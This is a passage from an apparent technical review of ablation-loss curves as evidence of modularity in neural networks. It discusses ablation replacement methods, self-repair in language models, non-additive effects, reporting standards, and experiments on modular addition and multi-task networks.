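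Gutknecht and his colleagues point out that researchers normally leave the later layers unchanged after an ablation, so a mismatch between those layers and their altered input may account for most of the damage. A small invented network shows how large this effect can be. Three neurons each output 1 when the answer is yes and 0 when it is no, and the two answers are equally common. The next layer sets the log-odds of yes to 10 × (sum of the three − 2.5). With every neuron working, the log-odds are 5 for a yes and −25 for a no, and the average loss is 0.003 nats. Setting one neuron to zero changes the log-odds for a yes to −5. The average loss rises to 2.50 nats, compared with 0.69 for giving each answer a probability of 50%, even though either of the other two neurons is still enough to determine the answer. Changing the 2.5 to 1.5 almost eliminates the loss, even with that neuron still at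 zero.

That change is a small example of refitting the decoder, which means retraining whatever turns the units into an answer. With an ideal refit, mismatch disappears and the rise in loss equals the information lost. Turning off more units can then never lower the curve, because losing information can't improve an ideal predictor. The curve also can't exceed the loss of a predictor that uses only the frequency of each answer. When a measured curve peaks before every unit is off, as Zhao and Zhang's curve for VGG16 did, the extra height must come from mismatch.

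Gutknecht and his colleagues use the identity to define vulnerability, the average number of units whose individual loss would destroy a piece of information. Vulnerability is 0 when three units each hold a copy of the answer. If the answer is instead the parity of three random bits, with one bit in each unit, vulnerability is 3, because any two of the bits give no information about the parity.

Such averages can hide modules. In one of the paper's examples, the target has two parts and the layer has four units. The first part depends on whether units 1 and 2 differ, and units 3 and 4 each hold a copy of the second part. Vulnerability is 2 for the first pair and 0 for the second, but 1 for the whole layer, the same as if a single unit held all the information.

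Block ablation finds these modules only if the experimenter records the loss on each part of the target separately. Removing the block {1,2} destroys the first part and leaves the second intact, and removing {3,4} does the reverse. Removing either {1,3} or {2,4} destroys only the first part. Removing any of the six possible pairs of units raises the total loss by the same 0.69 nats. The gap to random blocks is therefore zero, even though {1,2} and {3,4} are perfect modules.

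To test whether vulnerability predicts real damage, Gutknecht and his colleagues trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each network had three hidden layers of five neurons, which they set to zero one at a time. The rank correlation between a neuron's vulnerability score and the drop in accuracy was 0.47 in the first layer, 0.61 in the second and 0.83 in the third. None of the other measures (weight size, activity and a gradient-based score) correlated significantly with the damage in all three layers. The modest correlation in the first layer is consistent with the idea that information loss is only part of the damage. These results concern accuracy rather than loss.

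In an ordinary network, outputs are continuous and noise-free, so a single neuron could in theory encode an entire image in its decimal places. Mutual information is then a poor measure of what the network can use, so the researchers had to round each neuron's output to one of eight levels, choosing at random between the two nearest levels.

In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past each layer, so removing a layer may remove a lot of computation without losing much information. A sufficiently powerful refitted decoder could redo that computation, so a low loss after refitting doesn't establish separability. If the loss is high with the original decoder but low after a light refit, the information survived but the later layers couldn't use it without adjustment. This result is weak evidence against a division into modules.

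### Modules whose units have no clear meaning

None of this requires monosemantic units, which each respond to a single concept. A language model could have a block of 20 polysemantic neurons, each of which responds to a mixture of closing brackets, hexadecimal colours and error messages. If the model uses all three features mainly to predict computer code, removing the block will worsen its predictions of code far more than its predictions of other text, so the block can still be a module for code.

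Polysemantic neurons are also weak evidence about how a network stores its features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that superposition can produce them, but that they also arise in models with spare capacity, where features don't have to share neurons.

Ablation works poorly when two modules share the same neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and handles two unrelated yes-or-no tasks, A and B, whose answers are *a* = ±1 and *b* = ±1. The neurons output *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. The next layer recovers *a* as half the sum of these outputs and *b* as half their difference, and gives the correct answer to each task log-odds of 5.

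If an experimenter sets the second neuron to zero, both recovered values become (*a* + *b*)/2. This value is correct when *a* and *b* agree and zero when they don't, so the loss on each task rises by 0.34 nats on average. Removing the first neuron gives the same result, so by this test the layer has no modules.

The experimenter could instead remove a direction. Removing the direction in which the two outputs are opposite eliminates *b* and leaves *a* intact, so the loss on task B rises by 0.69 nats and the loss on task A doesn't change. Removing the direction in which the outputs are equal does the reverse. The two tasks are therefore separate, but they use different directions rather than different neurons.

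Saha and colleagues turn this idea into three nested definitions. In the strictest, the computations occupy different sets of neurons. The second allows a rotation of the axes, as in the two-neuron example. The third allows any reversible linear change of axes that keeps distortion of the space within a limit, so the new axes need not be at right angles. Anything that counts as modular under one definition also counts under the looser ones. But a search with more freedom is more likely to find an accidental separation, so results under the looser definitions depend more heavily on held-out data. Saha and colleagues also note that a computation spread over many neurons may not separate in any basis.

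A single basis may not be enough, either. Bushnaq imagines a language model that represents 1,000 animals as directions in a 50-dimensional space, whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits look up facts about elephants by reading the elephant direction, while others read the size direction, which the model also uses for houses and economies. Each animal direction is a mixture of the 50 attributes, so removing size slightly alters the representation of nearly every animal. The circuits that read these directions could still be separate. Bushnaq suggests first breaking up the weights into simple circuits, then working out the features from the directions those circuits read and write.

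Low loss under block ablation is therefore much more informative than high loss. If a few blocks can do a task with the rest of the network off, beat random blocks, and show selectivity on fresh data, that is good evidence of modularity. High loss may occur because the experimenter drew the blocks badly, chose the wrong basis, or measured mostly mismatch. It can refute the claim that these particular blocks are modules, but not the claim that the network has modules of some kind.

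This could make the general claim impossible to refute, because a researcher could answer every failure to find modules by proposing another basis. It seems more reasonable to treat each failure as some evidence against modularity, and as stronger evidence when the search was wide and could find modules deliberately built into a comparable network. A researcher who still believes in the modules should then say which basis or grouping would reveal them.

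### Rare failures

Low loss is also imperfect evidence, because an average can hide rare but severe failures. Suppose removing a block raises the loss by 8 nats on one token in 10,000 and has no effect on the rest. The probability of the correct token falls about 3,000-fold in those rare cases, but the average loss rises by only 0.0008 nats. An experimenter who tests 10,000 tokens has a 37% chance of seeing no failures.

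The problem probably grows as models improve. Bushnaq suggests that destroying 95% of a model's circuits might change GPT-2's output considerably but GPT-4's much less, because GPT-4's remaining 5% could still handle many of the most common predictions. This conjecture is plausible because much of any text is easy to predict, and the circuits that distinguish a strong model from a weak one may matter mainly for the rest.

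I think the asymmetry survives this objection in a weaker form.

Low average loss supports a claim about the kinds of text that were common in the test, but it is weak evidence about kinds that were rare or missing. The same limit applies to selectivity results. For example, removing a block that handles code might leave the average loss on ordinary prose unchanged and still ruin the model's predictions on the occasional sentence that quotes a file path.

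It helps to report the share of tokens whose loss rises by more than, say, 1 nat, as well as the average rise, and to build test sets in which the rare cases are common. These measurements can also show that a division into modules is better than its average suggests. For example, a mean rise of 0.5 nats could come from a rise of 10 nats on 5% of tokens and none on the rest, in which case the blocks work independently on 95% of the text.

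### How precise a claim of modularity can be

The cutoff for calling a rise in loss low is partly a matter of choice. In *Dmitry's Koan*, the interpretability researcher Dmitry Vaintrob argues that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision."

He illustrates this with two extremes, neither of which is a sensible target. At one, a researcher predicts each token from counts of sequences of up to three or four tokens. These counts account for most of the difference in loss between an untrained network and a Llama model with 80 billion parameters, yet they predict text less well than OpenAI's GPT-1. At the other, a researcher tries to explain every detail of the network, including noise from the data and accidents of training.

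Restricting the explanation to whatever improves predictions on fresh text doesn't solve the problem. Vaintrob gives the example of a quotation from obscure fan fiction that a few dozen people have posted online. If the quotation appears in both the training and the test data, a circuit that memorised it reduces the test loss, but few people would want an account of the network's main divisions to include that circuit.

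A percentage can make a rough approximation look precise. Researchers often report "loss recovered", the share of the gap between a ruined network and the intact one that an altered network closes. A reply to one of Bushnaq's posts gives an example with losses of 13 nats for the ruined network, 2 for the intact one and 3 for the altered one. The altered network recovers about 90% of the loss, but the typical probability it gives the correct token is 37% of the intact network's. The damage also looks larger when measured by training compute. Bushnaq estimates that inserting a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a layer's activity as a sum of a few learned directions, usually reduces a language model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

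An ablation-loss curve needs reference points. If a network with most of its blocks off predicts no better than a model that only counts short sequences, the remaining blocks may contain little more than common phrases. Marking the losses of such a counting model and of some smaller trained models on the vertical axis would show how the ablated network compares with them.

The number of parts a network appears to need also depends on how large a rise in loss the experimenter accepts. With the five independent dog-breed circuits, three are enough if the limit is 0.05 nats, four if it is 0.02, and all five if it is 0.01. Near the intact end of the curve, each additional circuit cuts the loss by a factor of about 2.7. Vaintrob warns of this kind of exponential relationship in networks that draw parallel inferences.

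A claim that two blocks are separate modules should therefore include a tolerance, such as "to within 0.1 nats on Python code". Almost any division meets a loose enough tolerance, but almost none meets a very strict one, because some memorised phrase or minor interaction will involve both blocks. A division is more convincing if it beats random blocks over a wide range of tolerances than if it does so at only one.

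Vaintrob also proposes a way to study a network at a chosen precision. The researcher picks a loss between that of an untrained network and that of the finished model, finds a weaker version of the model with that loss, such as a copy saved earlier in training, and repeats the experiment on it. Vaintrob admits that this takes a lot of resources and doubts that it is generally useful. Many developers also don't release earlier copies. Where they do, an experimenter could test whether blocks chosen in the finished model still beat random ones in a copy whose loss before ablation matches that of the ablated finished model. A failure would be hard to interpret, because training may have rearranged the circuits in the meantime.

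## How the method of ablation changes the curve

Switching off a unit means replacing its value with another, and the height of the curve depends heavily on the replacement. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) switched off a random half of the attention neurons (the numbers that attention heads compute) in Mistral 7B, an open language model. The loss rose by 0.46 nats with one kind of replacement and by 3.99 nats with another.

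### Choosing the replacement value

Researchers mainly choose from these methods:

- Zero ablation sets the unit's output to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the unit's average output over a dataset.
- Resample ablation uses the unit's output on some other input, picked at random.
- Counterfactual ablation uses the unit's output on a matched input that lacks the information the task needs. For a sentence about Mary and John, that could be the same sentence with different names.
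- Optimal ablation uses the constant that gives the lowest average loss.
- Peak ablation uses the unit's most common output.

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement doesn't depend on the current input. Counterfactual ablation is only partial, because the matched sentence shares most of its words with the original and the replacement may carry some of the same information. Counterfactual ablation also needs a matched sentence for every input, which is feasible for sentences built from a template but much harder for ordinary text.

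Li and Janson, who proposed optimal ablation in 2024, argue for it by distinguishing two ways that replacing a unit's output can do harm. The replacement deletes the unit's information about the input, and it may also give the later layers false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a neuron outputs zero only when the text is in French. Setting it to zero on an English text removes information, but it also falsely indicates that the text is French. This may conflict with the output of other units and put the later layers in a state that never occurred in training.

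To measure the effect of the deletion alone, Li and Janson search for the constant that misleads least, starting from the unit's average output and adjusting it by gradient descent to lower the loss. No total ablation can do better than the best constant. A randomly drawn replacement's expected loss is the average of the losses from its possible values, so it can't be lower than the best constant's loss. Every total ablation deletes the same information, so any loss above the best constant's must come from misleading input. The best constant may still mislead a little, since there may be no value that the later layers treat as "unknown".

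In the invented network with three identical neurons, setting one neuron to zero raises the average loss to 2.50 nats. Setting it to its mean, 0.5, gives a loss of 0.35, and setting it to the best constant, 1.5, gives 0.00005, which is lower than the intact network's loss. All the damage from zero ablation therefore comes from misleading input. The neuron outputs only 0 or 1 in normal use, but 1.5 works because it has the same effect as correcting the next layer's bias, so optimal ablation amounts to a very light refit of the decoder.

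Li and Janson compared ablation methods in GPT-2-small on the sentences about Mary and John. For the median attention head or MLP, the loss gap under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the gap under zero ablation, 33.0% of the gap under mean ablation and 17.7% of the gap under resampling. The method also changed how units ranked in importance. Rankings from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with those from counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation. Removing units in order of their zero-ablation scores may therefore produce a curve based on a poor order as well as inflated scores.

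The choice of ablation method also affects judgements about whole circuits. With 1,000 connections kept, the best circuits had a gap 62% lower under optimal ablation than under mean ablation, and 88% lower than under resampling. The methods also differed in how the circuit that researchers had earlier worked out by hand for this task compared with those found by automated search. Under the other methods, the searches found smaller circuits with gaps 84% to 85% lower than the hand-built circuit's. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of equal size had a gap only 29% lower. Li and Janson infer that the other methods exaggerate the damage, because the hand-built circuit presumably contains the parts that matter. That seems plausible, but the fitted constants might also compensate for parts that the circuit lacks.

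Fitted constants can encode what the inputs have in common, though they contain no information about any particular input. With the partridge pictures, for example, the best constants for a fully ablated layer would bring the loss close to zero. To measure selectivity, an experimenter should therefore fit the constants on data from all the tasks together. The best constants also depend on which other units are off, so a comparison with random blocks is fair only if the experimenter refits the constants for every random grouping, which takes a lot of compute.

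Optimal ablation gives the curve that most favours the claim that the ablated units don't matter. Some researchers instead choose ablations adversarially, to raise the loss as much as possible.

Peak ablation, an alternative from the same year, takes less compute because it needs no training. Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that each neuron has a resting value, usually near zero, and departs from it when the input contains something relevant. They sort a neuron's outputs into narrow bins and use the midpoint of the fullest bin as the replacement value. The mean can be a bad choice for a neuron whose outputs form two separate peaks, because it may fall between them, at a value the neuron rarely takes.

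The cross-entropy curves for several models come from switching off random attention neurons in steps of 10%. The table gives the rise in loss, in nats, for Mistral 7B and for OPT 1.3B, a smaller language model from Meta. For resampling, the replacement values came from runs on random tokens, random characters or text generated by a model.

| Replacement | Mistral, 50% off | Mistral, 90% off | OPT, 50% off | OPT, 90% off |
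|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0.46 | 4.56 | 0.69 | 4.09 |
| Mean | 0.54 | 4.98 | 0.85 | 4.11 |
| Zero | 0.60 | 4.86 | 0.95 | 4.66 |
| Random tokens | 2.82 | 5.36 | 2.65 | 5.56 |
| Random characters | 2.63 | 10.82 | 2.29 | 6.16 |
| Generated text | 3.99 | 8.91 | 2.02 | 6.43 |

The choice of replacement value changes the curve's shape as well as its height. With half of Mistral's attention neurons off, random-token ablation raises the loss about six times as much as peak ablation does. With 90% off, it raises the loss only 1.2 times as much. The peak curve therefore starts shallow and then steepens, while much of the random-token curve's rise comes early. If a flat start is taken as a sign of redundancy, the peak curve suggests far more redundancy than the random-token curve, even though the network and the choice of neurons are the same.

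No method was best in every case. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, random tokens gave a lower loss than zero, mean or peak ablation when 90% of the neurons were ablated. Li and Janson argue that some fixed set of values must do at least as well as random tokens, so the zero, mean and peak values were all well short of the best constants.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the features (directions learned by a sparse autoencoder) that look most important under different ablation methods recur across training runs. They trained several autoencoders on the same model from different random starts, ranked each one's features by how much ablating them raised the loss, and checked how many of the top 50 had a close match in another run. In GPT-2, 46.6% of all features had a close match, but only 5.5% of the top 50 did under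 zero ablation and 4.0% under mean ablation. Resampling from all of a feature's values, including its many zeros, also gave 4.0%.

The figure rose to 83.0% when a feature was changed only where it was active and the replacement values were drawn only from its active values. In Pythia-1.4B, another language model, the same change in method raised the figure from zero to just 27.5%. A removal order based on zero ablation may therefore partly reflect the autoencoder's random initialization. But replacing only active values doesn't fully ablate a feature, because it preserves information about whether the feature is active.

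### Self-repair

Whatever the replacement, the later layers still run, and their outputs may change in response. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured this response in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The researchers used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that the baseball player Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's outputs on 15 other prompts.

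For each layer, they compared its direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred next token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and run every later layer on the changed input. If later layers did not compensate for the ablation, the total effect would be at least as large as the direct effect. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller.

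Part of the difference came from later attention layers that contributed more than before, which the researchers named the Hydra effect. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred token's logit but lowered it less after the ablation. According to *The Hydra Effect*, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest. The compensation tracked the lost contribution most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance and nearly all the compensation came from the MLPs. Self-repair therefore doesn't always involve a spare component taking over. Dropout can't explain the compensation, because the model was trained without it.

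Self-repair makes the ablation-loss curve too flat at the start when the experimenter removes units one at a time. Suppose a layer adds 1.0 to the correct token's logit, and later layers restore 70% of that when the layer is off. Removing the layer lowers the logit by only 0.3, so a ranking by single removals places it below a layer that adds 0.5 and has no backup. The logit drops by the other 0.7 when the experimenter later switches off the compensating layers too, so that drop looks like their effect.

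A method from July 2026 looks for the compensating units directly. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, first switch off a chosen set of units, *S*, and then ablate each remaining unit *u* in turn. The score is

score(*u*) = size of *u*'s effect with *S* off − size of *u*'s effect with *S* on.

The size of an effect is the average squared change in the logits, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model gave higher probability and ignoring any shift that all logits share. A backup scores high because it matters much more once *S* is off, while a unit that matters equally whether *S* is on or off scores zero. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring single units in the intact network can completely fail to identify backups, because a perfectly dormant backup looks exactly like a unit that does nothing.

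Gong and colleagues tested their score on GPT-2-small, again with sentences about two people. Earlier researchers had identified three heads, called name movers, that copy the right name to the output, and eight backups. Switching off the three name movers reduced the margin between the two names' logits only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues ranked the other 141 heads by their score, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup 94.1% of the time, compared with 60.3% when they ranked the heads by single ablations.

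The result was specific to the heads Gong and colleagues had switched off. Other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only about 40%. To check that the backups caused the repair, they switched off the name movers and held the backups' outputs at their values in the intact model, which lowered the margin by a further 0.57.

The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Across 12 further tests, the score's average rank correlation with measured repair was only 0.12, although it was positive in 11 of them. The experimenter also has to supply *S*, and a network with thousands of units has far too many possible sets to try them all.

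Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The order of removal therefore determines which heads appear to matter. The group removed first looks almost unnecessary, while removing the second appears to do a lot of damage. Both curves reach the same point once all 11 heads are ablated. An experimenter can reduce this problem by rescoring the remaining units after each removal instead of ranking them once on the intact network, because a backup's score rises once the heads it supports are ablated.

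The main danger in measuring modularity is that self-repair hides selectivity. If the name movers were in one block and their backups in another, switching off either block alone would understate how much the task depends on both. The problem should be smaller when most blocks are off, because many backups are off too. But if the remaining blocks include the backups and not the name movers, the network may perform the task by a route it hardly uses when intact.

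### Curves that fall

Removing a unit can also improve performance, for instance by reducing mismatch, so a curve may dip below zero. *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?* (Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, 2026) looked for such gains in three language models of about 3 billion parameters, using four benchmarks covering arithmetic, programming and language. For each model on each benchmark, the study set every attention head to zero in turn, kept the ten whose removal helped most, and tested every combination of up to three of these. It then measured the best combination on separate examples.

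Accuracy rose in all 12 pairs. SmolLM3 gained the most, going from 70.40% to 83.50% on 1,000 arithmetic problems after losing at most three of its 576 heads. Most gains were much smaller. On the programming benchmark, for example, SmolLM3's accuracy rose by 1.60 percentage points, or eight problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. Nguyen and colleagues also say they don't know how stable the chosen heads are across different samples of problems, and that their search could miss heads that help only in combination.

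They offer a possible explanation based on a small attention model that learns two tasks at once. The tasks share an input feature, whose correct weight is 0 for task A and, say, 2 for task B. The feature doesn't indicate which task is being done, so training settles on a weight of 1, which gives each task a squared error of 1. If a single head carries this feature and nothing else that is necessary for task A, removing the head cuts the error on A to 0 and raises the error on B to 4. The trained model was already the best possible compromise between the tasks, so removing the head improves A only by making B worse. In their setting, a random start leads to a suitable head with a probability of 4/9.

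Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that this mechanism explains the gains in real language models, but it suggests a test. When the loss on one task falls, an experimenter should check whether the loss on others rises. If it does, the head is selective in a useful sense, because it helps with some tasks and interferes with others.

These results are for accuracy, which can improve while cross-entropy loss gets worse. They would also look different if the curve compared the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's, because every mistake the ablated model corrects would then count as damage.

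### Why single effects don't add up

If the effects of single units added up, an experimenter could calculate the whole curve from one measurement per unit. But backups make the sum too low, and units that cancel each other can make it too high, as in a case Delisle and Tan found.

In the middle layers of many language models, a few tokens have extremely large values in a few dimensions, which researchers call massive activations. In the models that Delisle and Tan tested, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer's activity lay along a single direction. An autoencoder can reconstruct that direction with one feature that points along it, or with several features that point partly sideways, as long as their sideways parts cancel. Standard training often produces the second solution, with a different version in each run.

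Suppose two such features lie on opposite sides of the dominant direction, each at 80° to it. With both on, the reconstruction is perfect. With both off, the squared error equals the squared length of the missing activity. With only one off, the squared error is 8.3 times that, because nothing cancels the remaining feature's component perpendicular to the dominant direction. Ablating one feature at a time therefore makes each look vital, even though removing both damages the reconstruction less.

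One experiment on Qwen-2.5-7B compared the summed rises in loss from ablating 50 features separately with the rise from ablating the same 50 together. It repeated both measurements with only the part of each feature along the dominant direction removed, and again with only the part outside that direction removed. The rises in loss are in nats.

| Part removed | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
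|---|---|---|
| Whole feature | 5.50 | 5.65 |
| Along the dominant direction | 0.28 | 4.43 |
| Outside the dominant direction | 5.07 | 1.98 |

The other rows show that the features don't act independently, even though the totals in the first row agree to within 3%. Removing any one feature's share of the dominant direction does little harm, but removing all the shares together does a lot, so the sum of the separate effects is far below the joint effect. Outside that direction the features cancel, so the sum is more than twice the joint effect. The joint ablation needed a different number format because the usual one overflowed, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of this size.

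To correct this, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In GPT-2, the average effect of ablating one of the top 50 fell from 0.097 to 0.014 nats. Most of the apparent importance of the original top 50 had come from broken cancellation, so those features would have been poor candidates for parts of a module.

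The effects of other features come much closer to adding up. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 most active features for each prompt, switched off 384 random combinations of them, and recorded how the model's behaviour changed. They used 256 of the combinations to fit a formula that gives each feature a fixed effect and adds the effects together, then tested it on the other 128. The formula left some variation unexplained in all 57 settings, but often only a little. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median unexplained variation was about 2%.

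This test favors additivity. The fitted effects are averages over many combinations in which about half the features are off, and the best additive formula fits those combinations at least as well as the ordinary sum of single ablations. Sixteen features at one layer and one token position also leave less room for interaction than thousands of units spread across a network. Ma and colleagues found that adding a term for each pair of features improved the ranking of combinations in all 18 settings where they tested it, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. The pair terms helped more when they combined features to steer answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark, raising the correlation from 0.587 to 0.779.

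Ma and colleagues also rotated the 16 features at random within the space they span, leaving their total contribution unchanged. On the subject–verb task in Mistral, this raised the unexplained share from about 2% to 12%, and the original features did better in all 18 comparisons. The choice of basis therefore affects how independent the parts appear, even when the activity and the rest of the network stay the same.

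### What a published curve should state

Two ablation-loss curves are comparable only if they share the settings that affect the result. Besides the units, data and type of mask, a published curve should state:

- The replacement value, the data it came from and, for resampling, the number of draws. McGrath and colleagues found that single draws were noisy.
- Whether the experimenter refitted any constants for each mask, including the random controls.
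- The token positions affected. Nguyen and colleagues ablated heads at every token, while McGrath and colleagues changed only the last one.
- The order of removal, and whether the experimenter rescored the remaining units along the way.
- Whether normalisation could respond. Transformers rescale the residual stream before most calculations, so removing one unit can change the scale of everything else. When Gong and colleagues fixed the scale at its intact values, their success rate at ranking backups above other heads rose from 94.1% to 98.3%.
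- Whether the loss compares predictions with the correct answers or with the intact model's predictions.
- The number format, if a large ablation might cause an overflow.

To show how much the conclusion depends on the settings, the experimenter has to repeat the measurement with a different replacement, not just state the settings. Researchers have done this with three methods of ablation on Qwen2.5.

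## Experiments on networks with built-in, trained or pruned structure

Ablation is easiest to check on a network whose structure is known. Researchers can train a small network on a task with a known solution, or change the training so that separate parts form. If block ablation misses the parts of these networks, it will probably miss those of a language model too.

### Clusters of neurons in modular addition

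Modular addition wraps around, as hours do on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 when the modulus is 12. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained small MLPs and transformers on this task. Most neurons in the first layer responded in a wave that rose and fell a whole number of times as an input ran from 0 to the modulus. This number is the neuron's frequency, and neurons that share a frequency form a cluster.

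A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, identifies the clusters without ablation. The waves also account for nearly everything these networks do. MLPs with one to four hidden layers still get 100% test accuracy when each neuron's weighted sum of inputs is replaced with fitted waves.

The clusters all add to the same logits. With modulus *n*, inputs *a* and *b*, and frequencies *f*₁ to *f*ₘ, the logit of a candidate answer *k* is roughly proportional to

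*h*(*k*) = Σᵢ cos(2π*f*ᵢ(*k* − *a* − *b*)/*n*).

Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer. At a wrong answer the cosines usually differ, so their sum is lower. McCracken and colleagues prove that *m* frequencies drawn at random give the right answer a lead of more than δ*m* over every other answer, with probability at least ρ, if

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For a modulus of 91, four random frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead above 0.4.

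The researchers then took one MLP with modulus 91, removed neurons at random from one cluster at a time, and recorded the loss and accuracy. Two of the clusters had only four neurons each, and removing all four from either one changed accuracy very little. At least one of these small clusters probably partly duplicated a larger cluster with frequency 35. The small cluster's frequencies were all multiples of 7, and 91 is 7 × 13, so it could respond only to an input's remainder after division by 13, which the larger cluster also responds to.

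Accuracy can hide a lot of damage on this task, though. The main clusters in this network had frequencies of 35, 25 and 8. Suppose that each adds 10 times its cosine to the logits and that nothing else contributes. The formula then gives these results:

| Clusters running | Loss (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 35, 25 and 8 | 0.006 | 100% |
| 35 and 25 | 0.45 | 100% |
| 35 and 8 | 0.55 | 100% |
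| 25 and 8 | 1.17 | 100% |
| 25 alone, or 8 alone | 2.45 | 100% |
| 35 alone | 2.45 | 14% |
| None | 4.51 | 1% |

With only the frequency-25 cluster running, this idealised network gets every answer right, but the right answer's logit is just 0.02 above the next highest and the loss is 2.45 nats. The frequency-35 cluster alone gives the same loss but much lower accuracy, because it assigns the same logit to all seven answers that share a remainder after division by 13.

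These clusters would fail the comparison with random blocks. If they are equal in size, removing a whole cluster raises the loss to 0.72 nats on average. Removing the same number of neurons evenly from all three would raise it to only 0.045, assuming this shrinks each wave by a third without distorting it. The gap to random blocks is therefore about −0.68 nats, even though the clusters are real and each produces its wave without the others. The comparison is designed to detect parts that some inputs don't need, but every cluster contributes to every answer.

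Checking whether effects on the logits add up wouldn't identify the clusters either, because in a network with one hidden layer the effects of any groups of neurons add up, even random groups. Splitting the answer into parts would help more. In the idealised network, the frequency-35 cluster alone predicts the answer's remainder after division by 13 with a loss of 0.51 nats, compared with 2.56 for guessing, and gives no information about the remainder after division by 7. A random third of the neurons would give some information about both. But an experimenter would have to know in advance that these remainders were worth measuring, and the other two clusters don't correspond to any part of the answer this simple.

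The number of clusters also affects the curve. An MLP with one hidden layer and no trained embedding (a learned list of numbers for each input) uses all 45 possible frequencies when the modulus is 91. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a layer or a trained embedding reduces the number of frequencies to a handful. If all 45 are equally strong, *h* is 45.5 higher for the right answer than for any other, and removing a cluster lowers this lead by at most 2. In the three-cluster network, removing frequency 35 cuts the lead from 0.59 to 0.03. The curve can therefore start almost flat or rise immediately, depending on the number of frequencies, even when networks solve the same problem by the same method.

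### Penalising weights in a network with five tasks

In modular addition, every cluster works on the same task. Shi and colleagues instead trained one network on five arithmetic rules and examined whether training separated the rules within the network. The network has three hidden layers of 300 neurons. It takes two 7-bit numbers, *a* and *b*, and returns *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*) in separate groups of outputs. During training, a penalty on weight size pushes unneeded weights towards zero.

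To find out which weights serve which rule, the researchers set one weight at a time to zero and measured the average squared change in each rule's outputs:

score of weight *q* for rule *r* = E‖*f*ᵣ(*x*) − *f*ᵣ(*x*, with *q* = 0)‖².

Each weight therefore has five scores. These differ from rises in loss, because a weight that makes the answers worse can score as highly as one that improves them.

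Their modularity score, *M*, measures how far each weight's importance is concentrated on one rule. If *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the shares of a weight's importance that go to the five rules, its concentration is

(Σ*p*ᵣ² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5).

This score is 0 if the weight matters equally to all five rules and 1 if it matters to only one. A weight that matters equally to two rules and not at all to the other three gets 0.375, and one with 95% of its importance on one rule and 5% on another gets 0.88. *M* is the average score over weights, with more important weights counting more.

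Without a penalty, the median *M* over 30 training runs ended at 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 in the three hidden layers. With a strong penalty, *M* in the third layer rose from 0.52 after 1,000 passes through the training data to 0.88 after 5,000. The first layer remained much less specialised. The early weights appear to prepare information for several rules, while the later ones mostly serve one rule each. Dividing this network into modules that run from input to output would describe it poorly, because the rules share its early layers.

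The calculation can exaggerate concentration. A weight's importance to a rule counts only if it ranks in the top quarter of its layer, so a weight just above the cutoff for one rule and just below it for the other four gets the maximum score of 1. This probably doesn't explain the high values under a strong penalty, where the top quarter contains nearly every weight that matters. The cutoff is more likely to inflate *M* in the unpenalised networks, which would make the true difference larger than the reported one.

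Penalising the absolute size of the weights produced small, selective sets of weights, but penalising their squares led to larger sets, lower accuracy on the target rule and less concentration in the later layers. A penalty on squares hardly affects a weight that is already small, so few weights reach zero. Selectivity for the target rule also appeared, to varying degrees, when Shi and colleagues trained networks on logical rules or pairs of digit images instead of arithmetic on binary numbers, and when they used a small transformer.

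Weighting one rule five times as heavily in training didn't reliably make the part of the network that computes it more separate. Extra weight on *a*² or *b*² improved accuracy on that rule but reduced average accuracy on the others. Extra weight on *ab* or *a*(*a* + *b*) improved accuracy on all five rules, and the selected sets were more selective than with extra weight on *a*² or *b*². A loss of accuracy on other tasks is therefore a poor sign that a network has formed a separate module for the favoured task.

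The researchers then tested whether the selected parts could be recombined, without retraining, to compute *a*(*a* + *b*). They tried two arrangements. In one, the weights selected for addition computed *a* + *b*, and those selected for multiplication multiplied the result by *a*. In the other, separate parts computed *a*² and *ab*, and the addition part added them. Under the stronger penalties, both arrangements at least matched the full network's accuracy on this rule.

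This is a useful test of separability because the parts have to work on inputs that other parts produce. However, it also succeeded in networks trained without a penalty, where the selected sets were much larger. Even the unaltered network could in principle pass if the experimenter ran it once to get *a* + *b* and again to multiply the result by *a*. So success is evidence for small, separate parts only to the extent that the selected sets are small and don't overlap. The experimenters also rounded the outputs to zeros and ones between steps, which would remove small errors that might otherwise accumulate.

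### Training a network to form clusters

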